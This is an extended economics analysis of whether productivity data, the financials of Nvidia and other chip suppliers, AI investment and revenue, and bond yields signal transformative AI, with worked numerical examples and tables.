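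A boom in demand can also raise measured productivity. When a half-idle factory gets more orders for cooling equipment, its workers and machines produce more per hour with the same technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* uses a measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how hard companies work their equipment. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. On this evidence, treating the 2.5% as a sign of a technology boom would be a false alarm.

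Intensive use doesn't explain the whole gap. Some of it comes from workers having more equipment, and that part deserves more attention than CSIS's conclusion suggests. Total factor productivity can stay flat while machines make more machines, so a reading near zero is good evidence that technology is not yet improving quickly, but weaker evidence that automation isn't happening.

### The productivity J-curve

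Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology makes productivity look worse before it looks better. Companies have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and reorganise. This work creates something valuable, but statisticians don't count most of it as output, so productivity seems to fall. Later the new ways of working raise output, and because statisticians didn't count most of them as an input, total factor productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then rises above where it started, like a letter J.

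Suppose a company makes $10 million of goods a year with a fixed number of staff. For two years, a tenth of the staff work on reorganising the company around AI, so the company gives up $2 million of output. The new processes are worth that $2 million and return 15% a year.

| Year | Staff time spent on reorganising | Output that statisticians count | Output including the new processes |
|---|---|---|---|
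| 0 | None | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 10% | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 10% | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 3 | None | $10.3 million | $10.3 million |

Measured output per hour falls by 10% in year 1 and jumps by 14% in year 3. Correctly measured output per hour is flat for two years and then rises by 3%. A forecaster relying on the measured figures would miss the start of the change and then overestimate its size.

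Measured growth is too low only while the share of effort going into uncounted work is rising. If the share stays at 10%, measured output is too low but its growth rate is correct, as in year 2. When the share falls, measured growth is too high. BEA has added some of this work to GDP, including software that companies write for themselves (in 1999) and research and development (in 2013). Glaser and colleagues note that the 2013 change raised the level of GDP in every period but had little effect on growth.

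This limits how much growth the J-curve could hide. For productivity growth of 4.5% to look like 1.5%, the uncounted share of output would have to rise by about three percentage points every year. After three years, American companies would be putting an extra 9% of output, or about $2.6 trillion a year, into reorganising themselves, which people would notice. The J-curve could easily hide a gain of half a point for several years, so ordinary productivity growth is not a good reason to dismiss AI's effects, but the J-curve is a poor explanation for why the statistics don't show a transformation.

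Brynjolfsson thinks the dip may be ending. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He said the economy was moving from investment to a "harvest phase", but that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this. By September, BLS estimated growth in 2025 at 2.1% for the year as a whole, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Growth for 2024 as a whole was 3.0%, so productivity grew more slowly in the first year of the proposed harvest phase than in the year before.

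The J-curve is hard to test with national figures because it fits both slow growth, while companies are still investing, and fast growth, once the investment pays off. Mint cites a survey by an MIT initiative in which 95% of 52 organisations had no return on their AI projects. One would expect that result at the bottom of the curve, but also if the projects were bad.

Data by industry are more useful. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national pickup since late 2022, most of which comes from a few industries. If heavy users of AI were still in the dip, their measured growth should be slower, other things being equal. So either they are past it, or they are mostly technology companies that would have grown quickly anyway.

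### Free services and public services

GDP counts what people pay for. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, point out that search engines, social media and chatbots are free for many users, so GDP misses most of their value. If someone who would have paid an accountant $200 asks a free chatbot instead, they may be just as well off, but GDP falls by $200 unless they spend the money on something else.

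Missed quality improvements cause a similar problem. Suppose people spend $100 on a service one year and $100 the next, and the service becomes 25% better. If statisticians notice the improvement, they record a 20% fall in price and a 25% rise in output. If they don't, they record no growth. RAND notes that missing such improvements overstates inflation and understates output and productivity.

GDP also measures productivity gains poorly in services that nobody sells. BLS leaves government and most non-profits out of its main productivity series because statisticians estimate their output mainly from inputs such as staff pay. If a tax office used AI to process twice as many returns with the same staff, measured GDP would hardly change. If it processed the same number with half the staff, measured GDP would fall.

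All of these problems cause missed alarms, and better data in later years would not necessarily correct them. But free services and poorly measured quality existed long before chatbots, so, as with the J-curve, growth figures become less accurate only if uncounted output is growing faster than before.

### When prices collapse

BEA and BLS cannot add up haircuts and computing directly, so they weight each product by its price. The weights change over time, and BLS calls its output measure a "chain-type, current-weighted index". For each pair of neighbouring periods, the method calculates growth at the old prices and again at the new ones, takes the geometric mean of the two, and links the results across periods.

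Suppose people spend $5 of every $100 on AI services. Each year they use ten times as much AI, and its price falls by 95%. Everything else stays the same.

| Year | Units of AI used | Spending on AI | Growth in total output, weights updated | Growth in total output, year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $5.00 | | |
| 1 | 50 | $2.50 | 22% | 45% |
| 2 | 500 | $1.25 | 12% | 310% |
| 3 | 5,000 | $0.63 | 6% | 756% |

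In year 1, growth is 45% at the old prices and 2.4% at the new prices, and the geometric mean of the two is 22%. The use of AI grows tenfold every year, but its effect on measured growth roughly halves each time because people spend less and less on it. If statisticians kept the year-0 prices instead of updating the weights, they would create a false alarm, since GDP would seem to explode only because computing was once expensive.

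Measuring growth at current prices can also hide a warning. Current prices reflect what one more unit of AI is worth to its buyers, which is the right thing to measure for living standards. But someone worried about losing control of AI cares about how much AI there is and what it can do, and in the example the amount of AI grows a thousandfold while measured growth slows. A count of AI computing capacity, in units that don't depend on price, would be a better guide to that risk.

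After falling for decades, the prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National Memo, as demand for chips outran supply. Companies that bought the same equipment as before would have spent more on it, so any indicator based on computing's share of spending in current dollars could rise even if companies bought no more chips.

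## AI investment and the concentration of revenue at chip suppliers

Company accounts avoid some of the problems of official statistics because they appear within weeks of the end of a quarter and companies rarely revise them. The accounts of chip suppliers also record spending that comes near the start of any AI transformation, because developers must pay for computing power before they can sell what it produces.

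### Why chip orders come early

Cloud companies order chips and build data centres. AI developers such as OpenAI then rent the data centres, train models in them and sell access to the models, and any gain in productivity comes after that.

Some contracts extend years into the future. In August 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, agreed to guarantee part of the cost of a data-centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, the first buildings should be ready in the fiscal year that starts in early 2028.

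TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips, along with most of the AI chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. It took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to industry estimates. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory that AI chips need. TSMC and the memory makers get paid whichever designer sells the most chips, so their sales of AI parts are in principle a better guide to total AI investment than Nvidia's sales. TSMC's figures also come out sooner, because Taiwanese companies must publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. The drawback is that all four companies also sell to makers of phones and computers.

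Chip orders reflect what buyers expect to earn from AI, and there are few large buyers. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital expenditure forecast for the five biggest in 2026: $200 billion for Amazon, $180 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), $175 billion for Microsoft, $135 billion for Meta and $65 billion for Oracle, or $755 billion in total. The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration as the sum of the squared shares, is 0.22, the same as for 4.5 companies of equal size. The orders therefore largely reflect the judgment of five boards that read the same research and watch one another, so if one is too optimistic about AI, the others probably are too.

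### Nvidia's quarter to October 2026

For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% on a year earlier. Data-centre revenue, which comes mostly from AI chips and the equipment that connects them, was $107.6 billion, up 110%. The gross margin was 74.8%, so the products cost Nvidia about 25 cents for every dollar of sales.

Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Three months earlier these commitments stood at $279 billion, and three months before that at $119 billion. Most of the latest increase was for memory. Purchases due in the fiscal year to January 2028 rose from $87 billion to $203 billion in one quarter.

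These commitments are useful evidence because Nvidia loses money if its sales forecast is wrong, but they largely repeat that forecast. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, which would bring the fiscal year to about $424 billion, and growth of about 75% the following year, to roughly $740 billion. At a gross margin of 72–73%, Nvidia would need to spend just over $200 billion on parts and manufacturing to reach that revenue. Forecasters should therefore not count the forecast and the commitments as two separate pieces of evidence.

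At the October rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes to $430 billion a year. That is about 1.4% of US GDP, which Wachter and Wachter project at $31.5 trillion for 2026, and about 0.35% of world output, assuming roughly $120 trillion. A year earlier the US ratio was about 0.7%. These percentages only give a sense of scale, because Nvidia sells worldwide and GDP counts the value a company adds, not its sales.

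Nvidia's data-centre revenue cannot keep doubling as a share of US GDP for long. If that revenue grew by 75–110% a year while GDP grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation, it would reach 10% of GDP in three to four years. For comparison, all private fixed investment in the US, including housing, is now about 17% of GDP. By around 2030, either Nvidia's growth will have slowed sharply or the US economy will look very different.

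### Three measures of concentration

Commentators use "concentration" for several different things, and only some of them have changed much since 2025.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales to large cloud companies, relative to the five biggest spenders' capital expenditure | About 37% | About 32% |
| Nvidia's share of the S&P 500's value | 8.3% (August) | 8.3% (October), about 5% (early December) |
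| The five companies' capital expenditure, relative to US GDP | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The top row is a rough substitute for Nvidia's share of chip sales, which is hard to define because Google and Amazon use many of the chips they design instead of selling them. It multiplies Nvidia's October-quarter sales to large cloud companies by four. Those sales were $60.1 billion, up 71% from a year earlier, while the five companies' spending roughly doubled. The small fall in the ratio could mean that cloud companies bought more of other designers' chips or spent more on buildings and power. Neither change would show whether transformative AI is closer. If Google's chips replaced Nvidia's, for example, Nvidia's share would collapse, but AI progress might speed up.

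Nvidia's share of the stock market has been an even worse guide. In August 2025 it passed 8% of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Mint's *Nvidia share price* (2025) described this as the highest weight any stock had ever had. Nvidia's weight was almost the same on 9 October 2026, at 8.34%, according to iProfesional's *La dependencia de Wall Street crece* (2026), although its quarterly revenue had more than doubled. By 6 November its weight was about 6%. The early-December figure in the table is an estimate that assumes the rest of the index stayed level.

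Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft together made up more than 21% of the S&P 500 in the autumn, compared with 13.4% for the top three companies in the mid-1980s, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record*. The top three's share is a poor measure of AI because Apple has largely stayed out of the investment race. finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie unter Druck* (2026) reports that Apple's capital expenditure fell from $12.7 billion to $9.0 billion in its latest fiscal year, while Microsoft's doubled to $39.4 billion in a single quarter.

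AI spending as a share of GDP is the most informative of the three. The five companies spent 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and 0.8% in 2024. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The 2026 figure of 2.4% depends on company forecasts. Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* gives a higher forecast from Morgan Stanley, of $805 billion. The ratio overstates AI investment somewhat because the totals include Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the US, but it also leaves out smaller buyers.

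The AI investment boom is narrow. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports an analysis by Pantheon Macroeconomics, whose analyst called the weakness elsewhere "worryingly broad-based". If companies outside the technology industry were about to automate most of their work, they would probably be buying more equipment too, though they might instead be waiting to rent it from cloud providers.

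Spending on this scale is very likely if transformative AI is near, but it is also fairly likely if AI is only a good product or if the five boards are wrong. If those probabilities are 90% and 45%, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 10% probability of transformative AI within five years to 18%. The ratio would be closer to one if investment booms of this kind are common.

### Revenue doubled and the share price fell

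In theory, share prices give an earlier warning than revenue because investors pay for expected profits. Nvidia's share price and revenue have recently moved in opposite directions.

| Date | Market value | Latest reported quarterly revenue | Market value divided by annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $4.47 trillion | $44.1 billion | 25 |
| 1 October 2026 | $5.58 trillion | $96.2 billion | 14 |
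| 3 December 2026 | $3.64 trillion | $115.8 billion | 8 |

The market values for 2026 come from finanzen.at's *Think Apple Had No Business Surpassing Nvidia in Market Cap?* (2026). By 9 October Nvidia's shares had gained 23% since the start of the year, far less than the 103% growth in revenue. They then lost more than they had gained. On 4 December they fell 7.8% to $138.81, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Delays Quarterly Filing Following Internal Review* (2026). That was 24% below their price in August 2025.

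Some of the reasons concern Nvidia more than AI. Its directors are investigating the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and possible breaches of export rules. The company has also found weaknesses in its financial controls and delayed its quarterly filing, though it says its past accounts contain no misstatements. A forecaster who tracked Nvidia's market value would have mistaken some of the effects of a management scandal for news about AI.

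Other reasons for falls in share prices do concern AI. The fall on 4 December followed a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a wider worry that AI will not produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. But *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, rose 4% on the same day. Investors may have expected Anthropic to win some of the customers that OpenAI was losing.

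Nvidia's December price implies little profit growth under a simple valuation formula. If a company pays out all its profit and that profit grows at a constant rate, its value is its annual profit divided by the difference between investors' required return and the growth rate. Nvidia's profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter equals $261 billion a year, and its market value was about 14 times that. If investors want a 10% return, the implied growth rate is about 3% a year, which is below the recent growth of the US economy before adjusting for inflation. Since Nvidia forecasts 75% revenue growth next year, investors must either expect profits to fall back later or want a much higher return for the risk.

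A rise or fall in Nvidia's market value is only weak evidence for or against transformative AI, because market value reflects the profits shareholders expect from one company. An investor could expect AI to transform the economy and still sell Nvidia shares because they think competition from cheaper chips will reduce its profits. Revenue, unlike market value, records actual chip sales.

### Spending on AI and revenue from it

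Whether the investment makes sense depends on how much revenue the chips generate. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing. That is $68 billion annualised. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Deutscher, and the company had expected nearly 20% more. *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), a German investor article, notes that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months, and that the company has committed more than $750 billion to data centres by 2030.

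The two developers together bring in about $118 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the $755 billion that the five big spenders are investing in 2026. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that its owners want a 15% return, so each dollar invested has to earn 40 cents a year after paying for electricity and staff. At that rate, the $755 billion would have to earn about $300 billion a year, which is 2.5 times the two developers' combined revenue.

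However, this comparison overstates the gap in two ways. It ignores other income from AI, such as better-targeted advertising at Meta and the AI services that Microsoft sells through its own cloud. It also compares spending in 2026 with revenue from equipment that companies mostly bought earlier. On the same assumptions, the $226 billion that the five companies invested in 2024 would have to earn only about $90 billion a year. Allowing for this two-year lag makes the gap much smaller, although revenue in 2026 could cover the $90 billion only if developers passed most of it on to the owners of the data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) projects that sales from the new data centres will eventually add as much to GDP as the spending needed to expand them, but current revenue is far below that level.

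AI revenue is arguably a better early warning than chip spending because it measures what customers already pay for AI, not what suppliers hope they will pay. In Christiano's example, AI output started at 1.2% of human output and tripled every year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would take a little over two years to reach Christiano's starting point and five or six years to reach explosive growth. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but OpenAI's had stalled by November. The combined figure is worth watching because one developer can grow by taking the other's customers.

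### When suppliers finance their customers

A chip order is good evidence of demand when the buyer pays with its own money or borrows from an independent lender, but weaker evidence when the seller provides the money, as Nvidia increasingly does.

Suppose a chip supplier with a 75% gross margin invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, which spends all of it on the supplier's chips. The supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. Its $10 billion has come back, so the stake has cost it only the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips, and the deal makes sense even if it thinks the stake is worth only $3 billion. Its accounts show strong demand for AI, although no outside customer has spent anything. The higher a supplier's margin, the less it costs to create demand this way.

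Fortune (2025) reported a deal in which Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. The investments could cover at most half of that purchase, so the rest of the money must come from other sources. Nvidia also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in March 2026. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the industry, counts $101 billion of Nvidia equity investments in AI start-ups and smaller cloud companies that buy its chips.

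Nvidia supports its customers in other ways as well:

- It guarantees customers' obligations, with a maximum exposure of $118 billion. Up to $105 billion of that is for the Ohio site, which will use only Nvidia equipment. Each generation of equipment there could bring Nvidia $150–200 billion.
- It has $32 billion of agreements with "neoclouds", smaller companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. Nvidia sells them the hardware, promises a minimum level of income, and takes a share of the rental revenue above it.
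- It gives some large customers longer to pay. At the end of July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, or 60 days of sales, up from 45 days a quarter earlier.

If payment terms had stayed at 45 days, customers would have owed Nvidia about $47.6 billion. The longer terms therefore gave them roughly $15.5 billion of extra credit, more than the $14.6 billion by which Nvidia's revenue grew that quarter. The customers had good credit ratings and might have bought the chips anyway, but a forecaster who looked only at revenue growth would have missed the extra credit.

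The Ohio guarantee has not inflated revenue so far, because Nvidia's obligations start only when data centres are ready, probably in 2028 at the earliest. The guarantee will make later orders harder to interpret. Banks that lend against it are judging Nvidia's credit more than OpenAI's prospects, so their lending is no longer independent evidence about AI. If OpenAI cannot pay, Nvidia will lose a customer and owe money on its behalf.

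Nvidia's financing of its customers explains only part of the boom. In the October quarter, large cloud companies bought 56% of Nvidia's data-centre products, and they can fund much of that from their other businesses. Neoclouds, AI developers, governments and other companies bought the rest. Their purchases rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, which was more than half of the growth in data-centre revenue, and they include the customers that most need Nvidia's financial help. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects AI developers to provide about a quarter of the company's business next year, according to Fortune (2026). To estimate real demand, a forecaster could track sales to the large cloud companies separately and discount the growth in the rest.

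### Scarce supply or market power

A 75% gross margin at Nvidia could mean that buyers expect AI to be so profitable that they outbid one another for a limited supply of chips. It could also mean that Nvidia has few good competitors, which would raise margins even for a much less important technology. How strongly a high margin points to transformative AI depends on how much of it comes from scarcity.

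Kress told investors that demand still exceeds supply, and that Nvidia may pay suppliers in advance to expand. But Nvidia's margin was about the same a year ago, at 73.4%, when it sold half as much. If scarcity were the main reason for the high margin, the margin would probably have changed more as supply grew, unless demand grew at the same pace. The steady margin fits market power better, though the evidence is thin.

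Scarcity is clearer further up the supply chain. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% this quarter because components cost more and it is honouring prices it agreed earlier. Under its forecast, revenue rises by 12% and the cost of its products rises by about 27%. Memory makers and manufacturers are taking a larger share of each dollar spent on AI, so Nvidia's margin can fall while demand for AI grows. Nvidia also plans to raise its prices next fiscal year, so spending could again rise faster than computing power.

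Competition, by contrast, would make revenue understate the growth of AI. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, and a rival forces the supplier to cut the price to $20,000. If customers respond by buying 50% more of its chips, the supplier's revenue still falls by a quarter. This is another reason to count computing power as well as revenue.

### Inferring growth from investment

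Wachter and Wachter try to forecast GDP from capital expenditure. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. Under that assumption, managers who spend enormous sums must expect AI equipment to become much more productive, and one can calculate how much more.

The calculation starts with the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, before the boom. If that spending only replaced equipment that was losing a quarter of its value each year, the companies owned 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of it. Suppose they now want *m* times as much. From 2024 to 2027 they need to pay for:

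- the usual replacements in the first year, $155 billion
- the additional equipment, 620 × (*m* − 1)
- replacements for the larger stock over the next three years, 3 × 0.25 × 620*m*

These add up to 1,085*m* − 465. The companies' actual and forecast spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion, so *m* is about 2.7. In the model, the amount of equipment companies want is proportional to its productivity, so AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom.

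AI made up about 3.1% of output before the boom. Its growth to 2.7 times that size adds about 5% to GDP, spread over 2024 to 2030. To allow for further advances, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
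| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The scenarios' names are more dramatic than their growth rates. The "transformative" scenario adds about 2.8 percentage points a year, which would roughly double US growth but is far less than the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition. Even the "singularity" scenario adds only 7 or 8 points a year on average.

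The average extra GDP across the three scenarios is about 26%, but investment data support only the 5% gain. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chances because they represent the greatest uncertainty, so the other two scenarios are not evidence of what managers currently believe. The 5% gain is still about seven times Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7% rise in total factor productivity from AI over ten years.

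The estimate of 2.7 also has weaknesses. No company has issued formal guidance for 2027, and Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for that year, $1,090 billion, makes up 44% of the total. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the factor would be about 2.4 and the extra GDP about 4%, so this weakness matters less than one might expect. A more serious problem is that companies may be buying equipment now in the hope of later booms, in which case the current boom would be smaller than the figures suggest.

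Managers could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, and to races in which every company invests as though it will win most of the market. To check for such a race, they repeated the calculation for each company as though it had no rivals. The factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the implied boom is large even then. If the companies are holding back investment to keep prices high, the true factor is larger than 2.7.

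The model also assumes no bottlenecks, adding extra AI output to the rest of GDP at the old prices. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else were 0.5, the moderate scenario would add about 2% to GDP and the singularity scenario only about 3%, because AI would become abundant and cheap. AI companies' revenue would then fall as their output grew, and their investment could never pay for itself. Managers who spend this much must therefore expect the quantity of AI people buy to grow faster than its price falls. They know more than most economists about demand for computing, so their confidence is some evidence against strong bottlenecks, at least over the few years that the equipment lasts.

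In the version of the model where companies adjust at once, AI investment is the same in all three scenarios until 2029, the year the second boom would arrive, so it would give no earlier warning. Investment rises to about $1.7 trillion in 2028, then in 2029 falls to about $0.7 trillion if there is no further boom or jumps to about $5.8 trillion if there is one.

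## Interest rates as a forecast of rapid growth

Bond prices might give earlier notice than AI investment. Anyone who buys a 30-year government bond in 2026 has to consider what the money will be worth in 2056. Bond prices also combine the views of far more people than AI investment does, since a few companies order most AI chips. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applied this idea to AI. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect what investors know. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so the paper concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

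Economists have since tested the argument against bond prices and disagree about whether good news on AI should push interest rates up or down.

### Why expecting riches or death should raise rates

People save so that they can spend later, so they have little reason to save if they expect to be ten times richer in 20 years, and none if they expect to be dead. If many people came to expect either, fewer would lend and more would want to borrow, which would raise real interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because AI that makes everyone rich could raise them, while AI that kills everyone would make shares worthless.

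The same three authors set out the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). If the chance of extinction has its own term, their formula is roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²v

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Real interest rate | 3% |
| ρ | Impatience: how much people prefer spending now to spending a year later | 1% |
| γ | Risk aversion: how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer | 1 |
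| g | Expected yearly growth in consumption per person | 2% |
| δ | Yearly chance of human extinction | 0% |
| v | Uncertainty about growth, measured by its variance | Close to zero |

With a risk aversion of 1, which economists call log utility, someone who spends twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the example's 3% rate to 4%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, with no extinction risk, the rate would be 31%.

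The formula works only if extra spending matters less to people as they get richer. Extra spending might keep its value if AI creates goods that people badly want and cannot buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, because people would then have a good reason to save. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the related objection that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Growth would also not raise rates if people cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours'. In both cases, the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

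Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using two measures of real rates. The first was the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which measures real rates directly because the bonds' payments rise with consumer prices. The second was the yield on ordinary bonds minus forecasters' inflation expectations, for up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate typically rose by about half a point, compared with the full point expected under log utility.

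Real interest rates are related to expected growth, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The sample also contains no growth rates near 30%, so applying its results to growth that fast means extrapolating far beyond the data. There is less evidence on death risk. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there began to expect longer lives and saved more, which fits the theory, but no study shows how bond markets respond to a rising chance of extinction.

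### What a 10% chance does to a yield

Investors are unlikely ever to be certain that rapid growth is coming, so it is more useful to ask how yields respond to a modest probability of it. Suppose that impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1, and growth is 2% a year for the next ten years. After that, there is a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% and stays there, and a 90% chance that it remains at 2%. All rates compound continuously.

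A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth e^(−0.01 × 30 − 0.02 × 30) = e^(−0.9), or about 40.66 cents per dollar, if growth stays at 2%. If growth jumps, people in year 30 are hundreds of times richer, an extra $100 means almost nothing to them, and the bond is worth e^(−6.5), or about 0.15 cents per dollar. The price today is the probability-weighted average, 0.9 × 40.66 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 36.6 cents per dollar. This price implies a yield of −ln(0.366)/30 = 3.35%.

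| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | Price today of $100 due in 30 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.00% |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.35% |
| 25% | $30.53 | 3.95% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.30% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth within 30 years would raise the yield on a 30-year bond by only about a third of a percentage point. Even if explosive growth made the bond worthless to investors, a 10% chance of it would lower the price by at most 10%, which is a small change in annual yield over 30 years. Higher risk aversion would raise the yield little further, because the bond is already almost worthless if growth jumps. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures would have the same effect, so readers cannot tell from the yield alone which outcome investors expect.

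Putting average growth into the formula and ignoring uncertainty would give a yield of about 4.9%. Uncertainty lowers this to 3.35%. The effect is tiny for ordinary booms and recessions but large when investors can't tell whether growth will be 2% or 30%.

The signal is stronger in the rates that investors agree today for loans that start later. In the example, the rate for a one-year loan starting in year ten would be about 5.5%, and for one starting in year fifteen about 3.7%. But the signal is this clear only because everyone in the example knows when the jump would happen. If the date could be any time in the next 30 years, the extra yield would be spread thinly over all of them.

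### Yields around thirty model releases

Small effects are easier to find if economists know when news about AI arrived. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

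Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities between 30 trading days before a release and 30 days after. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower inflation expectations cannot fully explain the change. The falls usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

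Other events in those weeks could also have moved yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the pattern could be chance. They picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, falls as large as the real ones would occur by chance 4% of the time with a window of 15 days on either side, and 13% of the time with 30 days. The result is therefore reasonably strong over the shorter window and weak over the longer one.

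They then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This makes it harder to dismiss the falls as a coincidence, since coincidental falls would not be expected to match the changes in the forecasts.

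If AI progress lowers yields, they should have risen around the 13 "slower" releases, but they did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not bad news. On a broader Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast rose slightly on average around both groups of releases. Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 also mostly moved no more around the releases than around random dates. If the releases changed investors' beliefs about the whole economy enough to move government bonds, one would expect Nvidia's shares to move too.

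Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after releases of closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The sample has 24 closed and 23 open models. Relative to its trend, the 30-year yield was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 trading days before it. After an open release, it was 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points higher. The average effect across all 47 models was close to zero.

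Open and closed models use much the same technology, so if yields were responding to faster AI progress itself, they should have moved in the same direction around both kinds of release. Björkegren checked whether the contrast came from open models being weaker, further behind the best models, or Chinese, and none of these explained it. One possibility is that open models lead many ordinary companies to borrow and invest, while closed models mostly benefit a few rich ones. Another is that open and closed releases happened to coincide with different kinds of other news. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests Björkegren could not distinguish it from the trend.

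### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Taken at face value, the formula implies that investors responded to new AI models by expecting slower growth or by thinking an extreme outcome less likely, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. Alternatively, it would have cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or about 2.9 points over the 30 releases.

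Both falls are hard to believe. A fall of 1.5 points would remove most of the normal growth in consumption per person. For the yearly chance of extinction or abundance to fall by 2.9 points, investors must have put it at least that high to begin with, unless their estimate kept rising again between releases. A yearly chance of 2.9% adds up to nearly 60% over 30 years, and few bond traders can have believed that in November 2022.

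Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence against the idea that only the perceived chance of extreme outcomes changed. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would be equally worthless if humanity were extinct, so a change in the chance of extinction should alter both prices in the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also lowered their inflation forecasts.

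A more plausible explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds don't gain from AI. Suppose total consumption doubles over ten years (about 7% growth a year), but nearly all the gain goes to people who own shares in AI companies, and workers' consumption falls by 10%. With 1% impatience and log utility, the formula gives a rate of about 8% for the whole economy, but about 0% for workers, who want to save because they expect to be poorer. If workers are the ones who buy bonds, the market rate is close to theirs. The owners would want to borrow at 0%, so this explanation also requires something that stops them, such as limits on borrowing or the risk that their AI investments fail.

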